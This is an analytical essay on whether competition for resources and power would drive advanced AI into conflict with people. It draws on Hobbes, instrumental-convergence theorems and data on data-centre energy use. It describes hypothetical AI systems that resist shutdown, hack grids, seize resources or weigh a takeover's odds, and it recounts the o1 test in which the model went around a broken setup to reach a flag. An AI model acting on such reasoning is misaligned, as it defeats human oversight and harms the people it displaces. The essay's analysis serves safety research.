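# Whether competition for resources and power would lead to conflict between humans and advanced AI

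## The question and the argument for conflict

Researchers in AI safety, who study how AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it, ask whether people and advanced AI systems would come into conflict over resources and power. Suppose that an AI system runs in a data centre beside a city and needs more electricity. It could buy the electricity at the market price. It could break into the grid operator's computers and divert the supply. It could strike a bargain with the city, such as running at full load only at night in return for help with designing a new water system. Or it could pay for a solar farm in the desert. The city has choices too, including cutting off the data centre. Most of these options involve no fight, even though the AI system and the city want the same electricity. Anyone who argues that advanced AI would lead to conflict has to explain why the peaceful options would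 fail.

### What the words mean

A resource is anything a party can use to reach its goals. Electricity is a rival resource, because a kilowatt-hour used by a data centre is unavailable to the city. A mathematical proof is not rival, since any number of people can use it at once. Two parties have a conflict of interest when one's gain is the other's loss, as a tenant and a landlord do over rent. People routinely live with such conflicts without resorting to violence. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that people who worry about AI usually overlook that most conflicts do not end in war, because war harms both sides by killing people and wrecking infrastructure. He defines war as large-scale, sustained violence in pursuit of some goal, so an AI system's theft of a week's electricity would not count.

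The argument does not require an AI system to be conscious or have feelings. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law-review article with a game-theoretic model of conflict between people and AI, Salib and Goldstein (2026) count a system as having goals if its actions tend to bring about particular states of the world rather than others. A chess program is goal-directed in this sense within its game, because when its opponent blocks one line of attack, it finds another. Words like "want" and "seek", applied to an AI system, are shorthand for this pattern of behaviour.

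A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers, or people in general, would not want it to pursue, and it need not hate anyone to do so. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour that looks right, rather than by writing in a goal directly, so a system can pick up a goal that fits the rewards but is not the one they intended. Salib and Goldstein give two examples. In the first, engineers rewarded the wrong thing. They rewarded an AI for hitting targets along the course of a boat-racing video game, and it learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets again and again, instead of finishing the race. In the second, researchers trained an AI in a simple grid world to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields for protection. Although the reward was sound, the AI learned to treat shields as worth having for their own sake, and it kept collecting them when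 the researchers moved it to a world without monsters, where shields were useless. These toy examples show how a system can end up with a goal nobody chose, but not how often a far more capable system would do so, or how harmful its goal would be.

Misalignment comes in degrees, and a moderate amount is enough for a conflict of interest. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company whose AI system shares 40 percent of the company's goals would prefer a replacement that shares 80 percent. The company then has a reason to shut the first system down, and that system has a reason to resist, because it cannot reach its goals after a shutdown. Another difficulty with the definition is that developers and people in general may want different things. Salib and Goldstein accept that if two hostile groups each aligned an AI perfectly with their own narrow interests, the two AIs would be in conflict.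 Alignment, if it means only obedience to an owner, would therefore not be enough to ensure peace.

"Power" is the most ambiguous of these words, since it can mean control of resources, the chance of winning a fight, or the ability to get the outcomes one wants. An AI system with a large bank balance controls resources, but it would lose a fight if a technician could switch off its servers. Another system may own nothing and still have power over outcomes, for example by persuading the city council to build it a power station. The political scientist Jeffrey Hart's *Three approaches to the measurement of power in international relations* (1976) draws a related distinction between control over resources, control over other actors, and control over events and outcomes. Hart preferred to measure control over outcomes, because only that approach takes account of actors who depend on one another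 or have to act together. The oil exporters' group OPEC illustrates the problem with measuring power by resources. No single member can raise the price of crude alone, because buyers would turn to cheaper exporters, so owning oil does not by itself give a member control over the price.

An older definition, from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, ties resources to outcomes. In *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*, the tenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he calls a man's power his "present means; to obtain some future apparent good". Riches, friends and a good name all count as power because each helps a man to acquire more. This definition is useful for testing the claim that AI systems would "seek power", because a system could gather a great many means to its ends without becoming any better at winning a fight.

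### The argument in five steps

With these terms in hand, the argument for conflict runs as follows:

1. Some advanced AI systems will have goals that differ from ours.
2. Those goals will lead them to seek resources and power.
3. What they seek will be what people hold or need.
4. The two sides will not make and keep any deal that both prefer to fighting.
5. So they will fight, or the stronger side will dispossess the weaker.

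Salib and Goldstein think large-scale conflict is the default under today's law, and Goldstein, in separate work of his own, considers a war between AI and humanity relatively likely. They don't treat conflict as inevitable in either work.

Premise 1 is a modest assumption, given how easily training goes wrong in small ways. Premise 2 rests mainly on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Hobbes made a similar argument about humans in *Leviathan*. He attributed the "restless desire of power after power" to insecurity as well as greed, since a man cannot be sure of keeping what he has without getting more.

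Premise 3 claims both that people hold the resources in question and that they need them to survive, and each claim needs its own evidence. People hold both farmland and data centres, but they could survive without the data centres. An AI system that sought only data centres would be a serious problem for their owners and a lesser one for everyone else.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which does not follow from the first three. Two parties who want the same thing usually do better to divide it than to fight over it, because fighting destroys some of it. For premise 4 to hold, something must stop them from dividing it, such as a disagreement about who would win or a lack of trust that the other side will keep its word. Something must also stop them from reaching an unspoken deal to leave each other alone, which both may well prefer to a fight.

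Salib and Goldstein add a condition that the numbered list leaves out. The AI system must reason strategically, meaning it can anticipate what others will decide and plan around it. A misaligned system without this ability would not foresee that people have reasons to switch it off, so it would take no precautions and they could probably switch it off easily.

The second half of the conclusion, that people would be disempowered, does not require violence. People are disempowered when they lose the ability to shape what happens to them, and this can happen through a long series of deals that both sides made and kept. For example, AI systems might outbid the city for electricity year after year, in auctions that everyone regards as fair, until the residents have none. Premise 4 would be false in that case, but people would still be disempowered. So refuting the argument for war does not show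 that people would keep their position.

### Hobbes's three causes of quarrel

The argument is largely about things that two parties both want, but Hobbes thought that people fight for other reasons too. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he names three principal causes of quarrel: competition, diffidence (meaning distrust) and glory. Only competition, which makes men attack for gain, is about resources. Diffidence makes them attack for safety, and glory for reputation.

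Hobbes argues that two men who desire the same thing, and cannot both enjoy it, become enemies and try to destroy or subdue one another. They become enemies because there is no common power above them to enforce a bargain. Salib and Goldstein borrow his vocabulary for that reason, calling the present legal position of AI a "state of nature" because an AI system today has neither legal rights nor legal duties of its own.

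Hobbes's argument that people fight for safety is more troubling. Someone who farms and builds on good land must expect others to join forces and take it, and whoever takes it then faces the same danger. Hobbes argues that the most reasonable protection is "anticipation", mastering others before they can master you. Even people who would happily live within modest bounds have to expand, because some of their neighbours enjoy conquest and defence alone will not hold them off for long.

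In the data centre example, an AI system with all the electricity it could use may still have reason to act against the people who can shut it down. A government with no use for the system's chips may still have reason to shut the system down first, for fear of what the system might do later. Giving both sides more electricity would not remove these reasons for conflict.

Reputation differs from the other causes because men fight over it, in Hobbes's words, "for trifles, as a word, a smile, a different opinion". These fights are still partly calculated, since a man who punishes a slight forces more respect from the person who slighted him and, by example, from everyone watching. Whether an AI system would care about its rank is an open question, but people certainly care about theirs, so reputation could cause conflict even if only the humans cared about it.

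The three causes call for different remedies, so a forecast based only on scarcity will miss two of them. A quarrel over gain should fade if the resource becomes plentiful or if the parties would lose more by fighting than they could win. Fear depends on whether striking first gives an advantage and whether each side can tell what the other intends, and abundance does not help with either. Quarrels over reputation occur only when there is an audience.

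Hobbes also uses the word "war" more broadly than Goldstein, who requires actual violence. For Hobbes, war includes any period in which the will to fight is well known, so a long armed standoff between people and AI systems would already be a war. Goldstein's narrower sense is better for asking whether a quarrel would turn into fighting.

### How strong the AI would have to be

Hobbes starts from the premise that people are equal in that the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by teaming up with others. Everyone can therefore hope to get his way by force. People and AI systems may be far from equal, so Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems into three groups by power, by which they mainly mean the chance of winning a fight.

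Low-power systems are those that people can reliably control, even if the systems' interests conflict sharply with human interests. The article's example is GPT-4, which its owner could turn off instantly. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so it is weak evidence about how to classify more recent AI agents. High-power systems could reliably overpower humanity if they chose. Moderate-power systems occupy the wide band between these and have roughly human-level ability, "with large error bars in both directions". A misaligned system in this band has some chance of escaping human control but runs a real risk if it tries.

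Theories of war apply mainly to the moderate group. If the AI is weak, people switch it off and it loses its position. If the AI is overwhelmingly strong, it can take what it wants and lose almost nothing. Goldstein compares that case to people stepping on ant-hills, which nobody needs a strategic model to explain. Fear of a fight gives either side much reason to offer a bargain only when each can hurt the other, and knowing why bargains fail is useful only in that case.

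An AI system would have to be extremely powerful to rise above the moderate group. According to Salib and Goldstein, it could ignore the losses and expense of a fight only if it were confident of winning with almost no risk to itself. Its weapons would have to be cheap and leave the world's resources intact. It would also have to win before people could destroy those resources out of spite, as retreating armies have burned their own crops. It would have no use for trade with people only if it had so much time, computing power and energy that doing one thing never left it less able to do another. A system could be far more intelligent than any human being and still not meet these conditions. They concede an exception, as in the case of the city's electricity. If the input an AI system lacks most is energy that people need to survive, the energy needed to keep them alive may be worth more to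 it than their work.

Salib and Goldstein expect moderate-power systems to dominate in the short and medium term. That is a forecast about the pace of progress. Even if the band of moderate power is wide, a system that improved fast enough might cross it before anyone had negotiated anything.

This argument treats "humans" and "AIs" as if each were a single party, which is a simplification. Salib and Goldstein adopt it knowingly, following models of war that treat a whole nation as one player. They say it may be close to the truth for AI, since millions of copies of one system, with identical goals and the means to coordinate, would act much like a single decision-maker. But it is plainly false for people. The data centre's owner and the utility both profit from the electricity the AI system uses, while residents pay higher bills, so a fight over that electricity could easily have people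 on both sides.

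## Whether advanced AI would seek resources and power

Premise 2, that AI systems whose goals differ from ours would seek resources and power, rests mainly on instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different goals give a system reason to pursue the same means. More electricity would help both a system whose only goal was to prove theorems and one whose only goal was to breed roses, and neither could pursue its goal after being switched off. The plausibility of the thesis depends on how strongly it is stated, and it is easy to move from a modest version to an ambitious one without noticing.

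### The thesis in Omohundro and Bostrom

*The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, made an early case that advanced AI would seek resources and power. Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot, unless designed with special care, would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. It would do so without being programmed to, because these behaviours would help it pursue its goal. For example, it would resist being turned off because it can't win games while it is off. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His list includes the drives to protect oneself, improve oneself, keep one's goals unchanged and gather resources.

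Later writers usually quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that certain things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom names five things that would help in this way: survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology, and resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, which people can lack even when they have good reason to do something, such as file a tax return.

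Bostrom pairs the instrumental convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. For example, a highly intelligent machine's only final goal might be to calculate more decimals of pi. If the orthogonality thesis were false, one could hope that any AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would also have the wisdom to be kind.

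Bostrom argues that advanced AI would have reason to seek resources because they are so flexible. With mature technology, matter and energy would serve almost any purpose, including faster computing, backup copies and defences. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to plan better and to guard the planet. But he makes two exceptions. An agent that can't gather resources easily may find them not worth the effort, and rivals of similar strength complicate an agent's reasons for seeking resources in ways he says nobody fully understands. Both exceptions could easily apply to an AI system of roughly human ability in a world full of people.

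### Useful, pursued or seized

The thesis that advanced AI would seek resources and power can be read in three ways. The weakest reading is that resources are useful for most goals. A stronger one is that an agent will pursue more of them, and the strongest is that it will seize them from people.

Bostrom argues that resources and power would help an advanced AI reach its goals, then infers in the same sentence that it would likely seek them. Critics have challenged that inference. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, observes that being a billionaire would help him reach his goals, yet he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take time he values more than the money and he might well fail. One reply is that a superintelligent system would have to sacrifice little to get anything. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what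 the agent wants, so this reply assumes something about its desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to leave open. His answer is only half right, because the chance of failure does not depend on desires and should shrink as ability grows. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument first needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, so the claim about usefulness is not entirely simple either.

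It is harder to show that advanced AI would seize resources and power than that it would pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) says that money would serve many of his goals, but this doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. He also cares about other people, fairness and the law, and although he would sometimes compromise on these, he wouldn't abandon them even for a large gain. Agents have several goals at once, so other reasons can outweigh a strong reason to want something.

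Premise 2 requires that an AI system actually pursue resources and power, because their usefulness to the system would not by itself bring it into competition with anyone. The system need not seize them, since premises 3 and 4 cover whether it takes a resource such as electricity or buys it. But it must be persistent, because a system that wanted more power but gave up at the first objection would never reach the point where a bargain could fail.

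Thorstad disputes the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. A system could fight people over a regional grid without seeking that much power, so his objections weaken the argument for catastrophe more than the argument for conflict. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point by analogy with countries, arguing that a state that seeks power need not obliterate every competitor, since it may care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

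### The argument from misalignment

The informal argument for the extreme claim is that people will deploy many misaligned systems, and that misaligned systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad objects that misaligned systems need not do this. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument works only if the systems hardly mind disempowering humanity, or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the loss.

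Thorstad grants that training can give a system a goal nobody intended, but notes that many of the known examples involve very simple systems, and that language models already capture a great deal about what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose it was superintelligent and its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

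That exchange shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes one. It is weak evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a long task, when no one is asking and the shortcut is as mundane as drawing more than its share of electricity. An agent, like a person, can know a rule without giving it enough weight. Still, Thorstad is right that anyone who says small errors in training will grow into a willingness to disempower everyone has to explain how.

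### A theorem about keeping options open

The informal argument persuades few doubters, so several researchers have tried to prove formal results. The best known is in *Optimal policies tend to seek power*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021).

Suppose that an AI system must choose between shutting down for good and staying on. If it stays on, it then chooses between proving theorems and breeding roses, and keeps at it for ever. It cares only about where it ends up. The three possible endings carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3, but we have no idea which ending carries which. There are six ways to hand out the rewards:

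| Off | Theorems | Roses | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is the better move in four cases out of six, although nothing in the set-up favours being on. Staying on leads to two of the three possible endings, so the best ending is more often one of those two. With ten occupations to choose from instead of two, staying on would be the better move in ten cases out of eleven.

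Turner and colleagues work with a more general model, a Markov decision process. The world has a finite number of states, each action moves the agent from one state to another, and each state pays a reward. A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much the next step's reward counts relative to this one's. The power of a state s, as Thorstad sets out their definition, is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

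Here V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from s if it acted optimally, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. Subtracting R(s) leaves only future reward, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ nears 1. The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have. In the example, the power of being off is 2, the average reward there. The power of being on is about 2.67, because the agent can still choose whichever of its two endings gives more reward.

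The theorem applies when one branch offers everything another offers, after some relabelling of the states. The larger branch then has at least as much power for "most" reward functions. "Most" here means that if we shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour the larger branch as favour the smaller. By a second theorem, moving into the larger branch also tends to be the best action, provided the agent can't reach either branch by another route.

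Turner's result that optimal agents tend to seek power assumes that rewards attach to states, that the agent acts optimally to maximise their discounted sum, and that every way of reassigning rewards among the states counts equally. The environment must also have the right symmetry, with a copy of the smaller branch inside the larger one, and shutdown must be a dead end. Other researchers have since loosened some of these conditions. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023), for instance, argue from the goals that an agent could have learned in training rather than from all possible goals, though they still assume that it learned one of them. Turner has since argued that trained systems do not optimise reward.

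### What the theorem leaves out

The example does not involve electricity, land or people, but Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Thorstad replies that "power" in the theorem means only being well placed to reach one's goals, so even an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it.

Thorstad's neatest objection replaces the single "off" state with ten states in which the system does nothing but count sheep. The system can move freely among these states, which he calls Dreamland, but can never leave them. Ten of the twelve possible endings are now in Dreamland, so the same counting argument implies that most reward functions favour going in. If that prediction is right, engineers could easily remove the danger by offering every system a large enough Dreamland. If it is wrong, because any clever system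 would see that the ten states are much alike and value them alike, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, including whether systems avoid shutdown.

A defender of the theorem could say that goals tend to depend on the difference between proving theorems and breeding roses, but not on the differences among ten kinds of sheep-counting. That seems right to me as common sense, but it is a claim about which goals are likely, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed not to need such a claim.

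Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about a particular agent by shuffling rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options multiplies the shuffles that favour crime without changing his character. Training shapes an AI system's goals in a similar way, though less reliably, so the share of all possible goals that favour power is not the chance that a trained system will have such a goal.

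### When options cannot be ranked by power

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks sceptics overlook some truth in the claim that AI would seek power. He replaces Turner's rewards and states with a simpler model, in which an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. At each point, every available strategy gives a probability distribution over outcomes, and a wider set of these distributions means more power. The agent's goals are random, with no outcome favoured in advance and any preferences possible except indifference to everything.

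The results depend on what "wider" means. If one branch offers all the odds that another offers, plus some others, the random agent is more likely to choose it. If the branch widens the set of odds in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would accept a small enough risk to reach it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can come close to this, since they help with whatever goal one has, although he admits that the picture is idealised. If the wider branch only contains a relabelled copy of the narrower one, as in Turner's theorem, the guarantee is weaker: the agent is at least as likely to choose the wider branch as the narrower one.

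Real choices usually remove some possibilities while adding others, and it can then be impossible to rank the choices by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can choose one of two tools. A shield would let it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A lever would let it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless prefers the shield, which guarantees a perfect outcome, while the lever gives a five-in-six chance of one. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and three worthless prefers the lever, which gives it a one-in-two chance of the perfect outcome instead of one in three. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will choose. In cases like this one, predicting an agent's choice requires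 knowing something about its goals.

The difficulty is smaller for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. No position is better for any goal, and a position close to it is nearly as good. Tarsney expects such an agent to find power tempting unless its prospects are already excellent or the attempt would require great sacrifices. He thinks we may learn little from convergence in a world of many strong parties, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

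This is a problem for the argument for conflict. Salib and Goldstein's moderate-power systems, which could hurt people but might lose, are the ones for which failed bargains matter, but premise 2 is least secure for them. Systems that expect to win outright are the ones for which premise 2 is most secure, but they have little need to bargain. A moderate-power system that saw a path to overwhelming strength would be a worrying exception.

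Seeking power does not always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another named, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent would have reason to disempower others.

### Random desires and weak biases

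Gallow reaches a more sceptical answer with a similar test. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we draw at random from all possible desires. He assumes that we don't expect her to like any possible world more than another, that she is as likely to like a world more than average as less, and that learning how much she likes one world doesn't help us predict how much she likes another. Under these assumptions, if she faces a one-off choice between any two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either.

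Biases appear when there are more actions or a series of choices. Under a somewhat stronger assumption about the spread of her desires, Sia leans towards actions that leave less to chance. She also leans towards keeping her present desires, at least in many simple cases, and towards choices that allow more choices later. For example, if she can take one prize today or wait and choose from four others, and each of the five is equally likely to be her favourite, there is only a one in five chance that she should take today's. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking.

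A preference for having more choices later can even work against survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette leaves open more possible future choices, so a Sia with random desires is more likely to pick it. Gallow also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". Someone choosing a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still very unlikely to say either.

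*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, co-written by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes even the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow's weakest assumption is that how much a system wants one world is independent of how much it wants any other. A system that likes a world with a million roses will probably like one with a million and one. Also, even if each of two complete plans is equally likely to be the better one, nearly all the good plans may begin with the same step, such as securing a power supply. Gallow accepts that his probability distribution over possible desires is the right target for objections, but asks critics which distribution they would use instead. He says that two opposing biases affect early steps that open up later choices. More plans include such a step, which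 favors it, but those plans also leave more to chance, which counts against it. He does not know which bias is stronger.

Gallow and Tarsney disagree less about the mathematics than about what an agent might care about. Gallow's hypothetical agent, Sia, can care about how she reaches a result, so she may prefer not to interrupt her calculation of pi to collect resources. Tarsney's clearest results apply when two options lead to the same outcomes but one offers better odds, as when extra electricity improves an agent's chances without any drawback. An AI system that cares only about results would be closer to Tarsney's agent, while one that has learned to care how it does a job would be closer to Gallow's. Developers have some influence over which kind they build.

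### An incentive from persistence alone

Aaron Kingsley Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the dispute over random goals by starting from a single goal instead of a survey of possible ones. The goal can be anything that takes time to achieve and requires the agent to keep running with that goal in place. If people may step in and stop the agent, it should expect to achieve less. Its expected achievement is X − vL, where X is what it would expect to achieve without interference, v is the probability that people intervene, and L is the average loss if they do. If X is 100, v is 5 percent and L is 60, the expected result is 97, and lowering v would raise it.

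Clark offers this as a reply to Gallow, and it works within limits. He also concedes that the claim is nearly true by definition, and that it establishes the direction of the incentive but not its size. Broken hardware and rival agents impose the same kind of loss. In the example, the whole incentive is worth 3 units out of 100, so a countermeasure that uses more than 3 units would be a mistake. For a well-behaved system that people have little reason to stop, v is close to zero and the incentive almost disappears.

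The argument also supports only part of premise 2. It gives an agent a reason to fear interruption (what Hobbes called diffidence) but no direct reason to want anyone's land or electricity. It applies to resources only if they would make the agent safer.

### Bounded, short-lived and deferential goals

If instrumental convergence holds for nearly all goals, it should hold for modest ones. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, he says, it could keep using more resources indefinitely to check that there really are 32. Each check would be worth less than the last but would still have some value.

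He adds the condition that the agent faces no relevant downside and has no better use of its time. If the agent is already 99.9 percent sure of success, more checking can add at most a tenth of a percentage point. Seizing equipment to do that checking would lower its chance of success if the plan carried even a one-in-five-hundred risk that angry people would melt the paperclips down. A bounded goal may lead an agent to take whatever is free and unguarded, but it gives the agent very little reason to fight, unlike a goal that more resources always advance.

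Short tasks weaken the case further. Gallow's example is an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would delay the milk. Clark accepts that his argument doesn't apply to goals that can be achieved almost at once, or to agents that don't look far enough ahead. An agent that cares about nothing after the next hour has no use for a stockpile, but it also has no reason to worry about what people will do to it tomorrow if it grabs their computing power today. Companies may in any case prefer agents that keep working for months, and Clark thinks market pressure favors them.

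Deference is the hardest case for the thesis. An agent that is unsure what its goal should be can learn something when people stop it, and an agent that expects to make mistakes can hope that people will catch them. Both have a reason to leave people in charge. Clark grants this, provided that the agent's uncertainty is well calibrated and the people overruling it are reasonably sensible. An agent that became certain of both its goal and its own competence would lose this reason to defer.

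A deferential system could still compete for resources if its owner told it to. The ambition would then be the owner's, and electricity and money are useful for most goals, including people's.

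## Whether AI and people would need the same resources

Premise 3 is that AI systems will seek resources that people hold or need. Whether this is true depends on which resources an AI system seeks and whether it would ever have enough.

### Five resources

Energy is the clearest case of overlap, because energy used by one is unavailable to the other and people need a minimum amount to live. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need roughly 800 gigawatts (GW), all of it as food. Growing that food takes far more energy, because crops capture only a small part of the sunlight they receive. Energy supply can grow a great deal, though slowly. Fatih Birol, head of the International Energy Agency, expects the world to add about 12,000 GW of generating capacity in the next ten years, compared with 5,000 GW in the last ten, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial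 crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). More than 2,500 GW of power plants, storage and large consumers are waiting for a grid connection.

Land is rival too, and the Earth has a fixed amount of it. People need some of it for crops. Technology reduces the land, food and energy that each person needs, but only up to a point, as Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, a game-theoretic paper on whether people and AI would go on benefiting each other. Servers do not need fertile soil, so an AI system could build them in a desert that nobody farms. It would compete with farmers only if it wanted more land than the deserts could provide.

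Copper and steel are unavailable to others only while someone is using them. People can melt down a scrapped machine and reuse the metal, but they can't reuse burnt fuel. Mines can also supply more metal at a price. People need much less copper than fresh water to stay alive.

People could also survive without computing hardware, although hospitals and power grids now rely on it. A chip running one job is unavailable for another, but supply has grown fast. The world's stock of specialised AI servers is 18 times what it was in 2020, according to IEA figures in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, but shortages of memory chips and advanced chip packaging are holding back further growth. The shortages give people some protection, because an AI system has little use for extra electricity without hardware to run on.

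Human labour is the one resource on this list that an AI system can get only by keeping people alive. An hour spent working for one employer can't be spent working for another, and the supply grows no faster than the working population. People will always need someone or something to grow their food and care for them when they are ill, but an AI system with capable enough robots might stop needing human workers.

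### Today's demand comes from people

Data centres use a small but fast-growing share of the world's electricity. The IEA expects their consumption to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year by 2030, which implies that they now use about 500 TWh, a little under 2 percent of the 28,600 TWh the world used in 2025. Their consumption rose by 17 percent that year, while world demand rose by 3 percent. Facilities designed for AI account for about three-quarters of the expected increase to 2030.

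The strain on electricity supply is local. Planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would draw far more power than the grid there can now supply at its peak, though the IEA doubts that developers will build them all. A renewable power project takes one to five years to complete, and transmission lines can take three to five times longer, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*.

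The main dispute is over household bills, and largely over who pays for new power lines and substations. Communities near proposed data centres object that the cost will fall on them. The IEA has found no consistent link between data-centre growth and higher prices. Where the grid has spare capacity and the operator covers the costs it creates, other customers may benefit because more users share the fixed costs. Where a utility has to build and spreads the cost over all its customers, households can pay more.

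Everyone in that dispute is a person or an organisation that people run. The AI systems do not own the building they run in, and its owner would switch the servers off if customers stopped paying for the systems' services. Governments can therefore manage this demand with the usual tools, such as connection fees and taxes.

An AI system acting for itself would keep acquiring electricity after its customers had left, because the electricity would serve its own goal. A fee might slow it down, but there would be no owner to decide that the project was no longer worthwhile. Today's consumption figures show that the industry is building the equipment such a system would use, but they are not evidence of demand from an AI acting for itself.

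### Satiable and insatiable goals

A goal is satiable if, beyond some amount, more resources would not help achieve it, and insatiable if more would always help. For example, an AI system whose goal is to keep a city's water clean might need five megawatts and have no use for a sixth. A system whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible could always use more power to calculate more digits.

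For the water system, premise 3 is true only if the five megawatts come out of someone else's supply, and a solar farm in the desert would avoid that. For the pi system, a solar farm would only postpone the problem, because the system would next have a use for farmland and then for the land under houses. Premise 3 is therefore almost certain to hold for a capable system with an insatiable goal, unless another of its goals restrains it. Mohseni makes insatiable goals an explicit premise of his strongest claims and accepts that the premise could be false.

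Some goals that AI systems might pick up in training could be fully satisfied with few resources. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of a system that wants a high score for its work, which developers could easily provide. The essay compares this to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure people can eat honestly. Suppose an AI system already gets 99 percent of what it wants and is 90 percent sure that its developers will keep their promise to continue satisfying it. If a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, it should attempt one only if its chance of success is above about 89 percent. Developers could never get a system with an insatiable goal to 99 percent.

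It is hard to find out which kind of goal a system has. The essay reports two runs in which Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model from the company Anthropic, was offered a choice of rewards. In one, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity with $5 more for finishing the task. In the other, it refused to choose. It generally denied having preferences of its own. Redwood Research also warns about mixed cases. If most of a system's goals take few resources to satisfy but some are ambitious, satisfying the modest ones may leave the ambitious ones to determine its behavior.

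Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, expects at least some systems to be insatiable. One of several reasons he gives in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, a competitor would carry on. The argument requires only one insatiable system, provided it is powerful enough.

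Another reason is that training on hard problems rewards persistence. In a security test, OpenAI asked its 2024 model o1 to break into a program and read a hidden piece of text, known as a flag. The program failed to start because of a bug in the test, so the model searched the network, found a badly configured control interface and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the flag. The model was impressively persistent, but one flag was enough to satisfy its goal. A company that wants its AI to work hard on customers' problems has a reason to train for persistence, but much less reason to train for goals that can never be satisfied.

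Yudkowsky's more technical argument is better. If training leaves a system with a goal made up of a hundred odd pieces, he thinks at least one of them is probably open-ended. He would be right even if each piece independently had only a 2 percent chance of being open-ended, because the chance of at least one would then be about 87 percent. But an open-ended piece with very little weight might be outweighed by a goal of not harming people. Yudkowsky also says that a lazy system might build an energetic one to do its work, so satiable goals may not stay in control.

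### The sunlight calculation

Some optimists say that none of this matters much because space is so large. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. By the time its light reaches us, it has spread over a sphere with a radius *d* of 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, and the Earth blocks a disc with a radius *r* of 6.4 × 10⁶ metres. The Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

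The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, or 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. If AI systems one day surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, a structure called a Dyson shell, they would lose only that fraction of their energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. Optimists infer that they would leave the gap.

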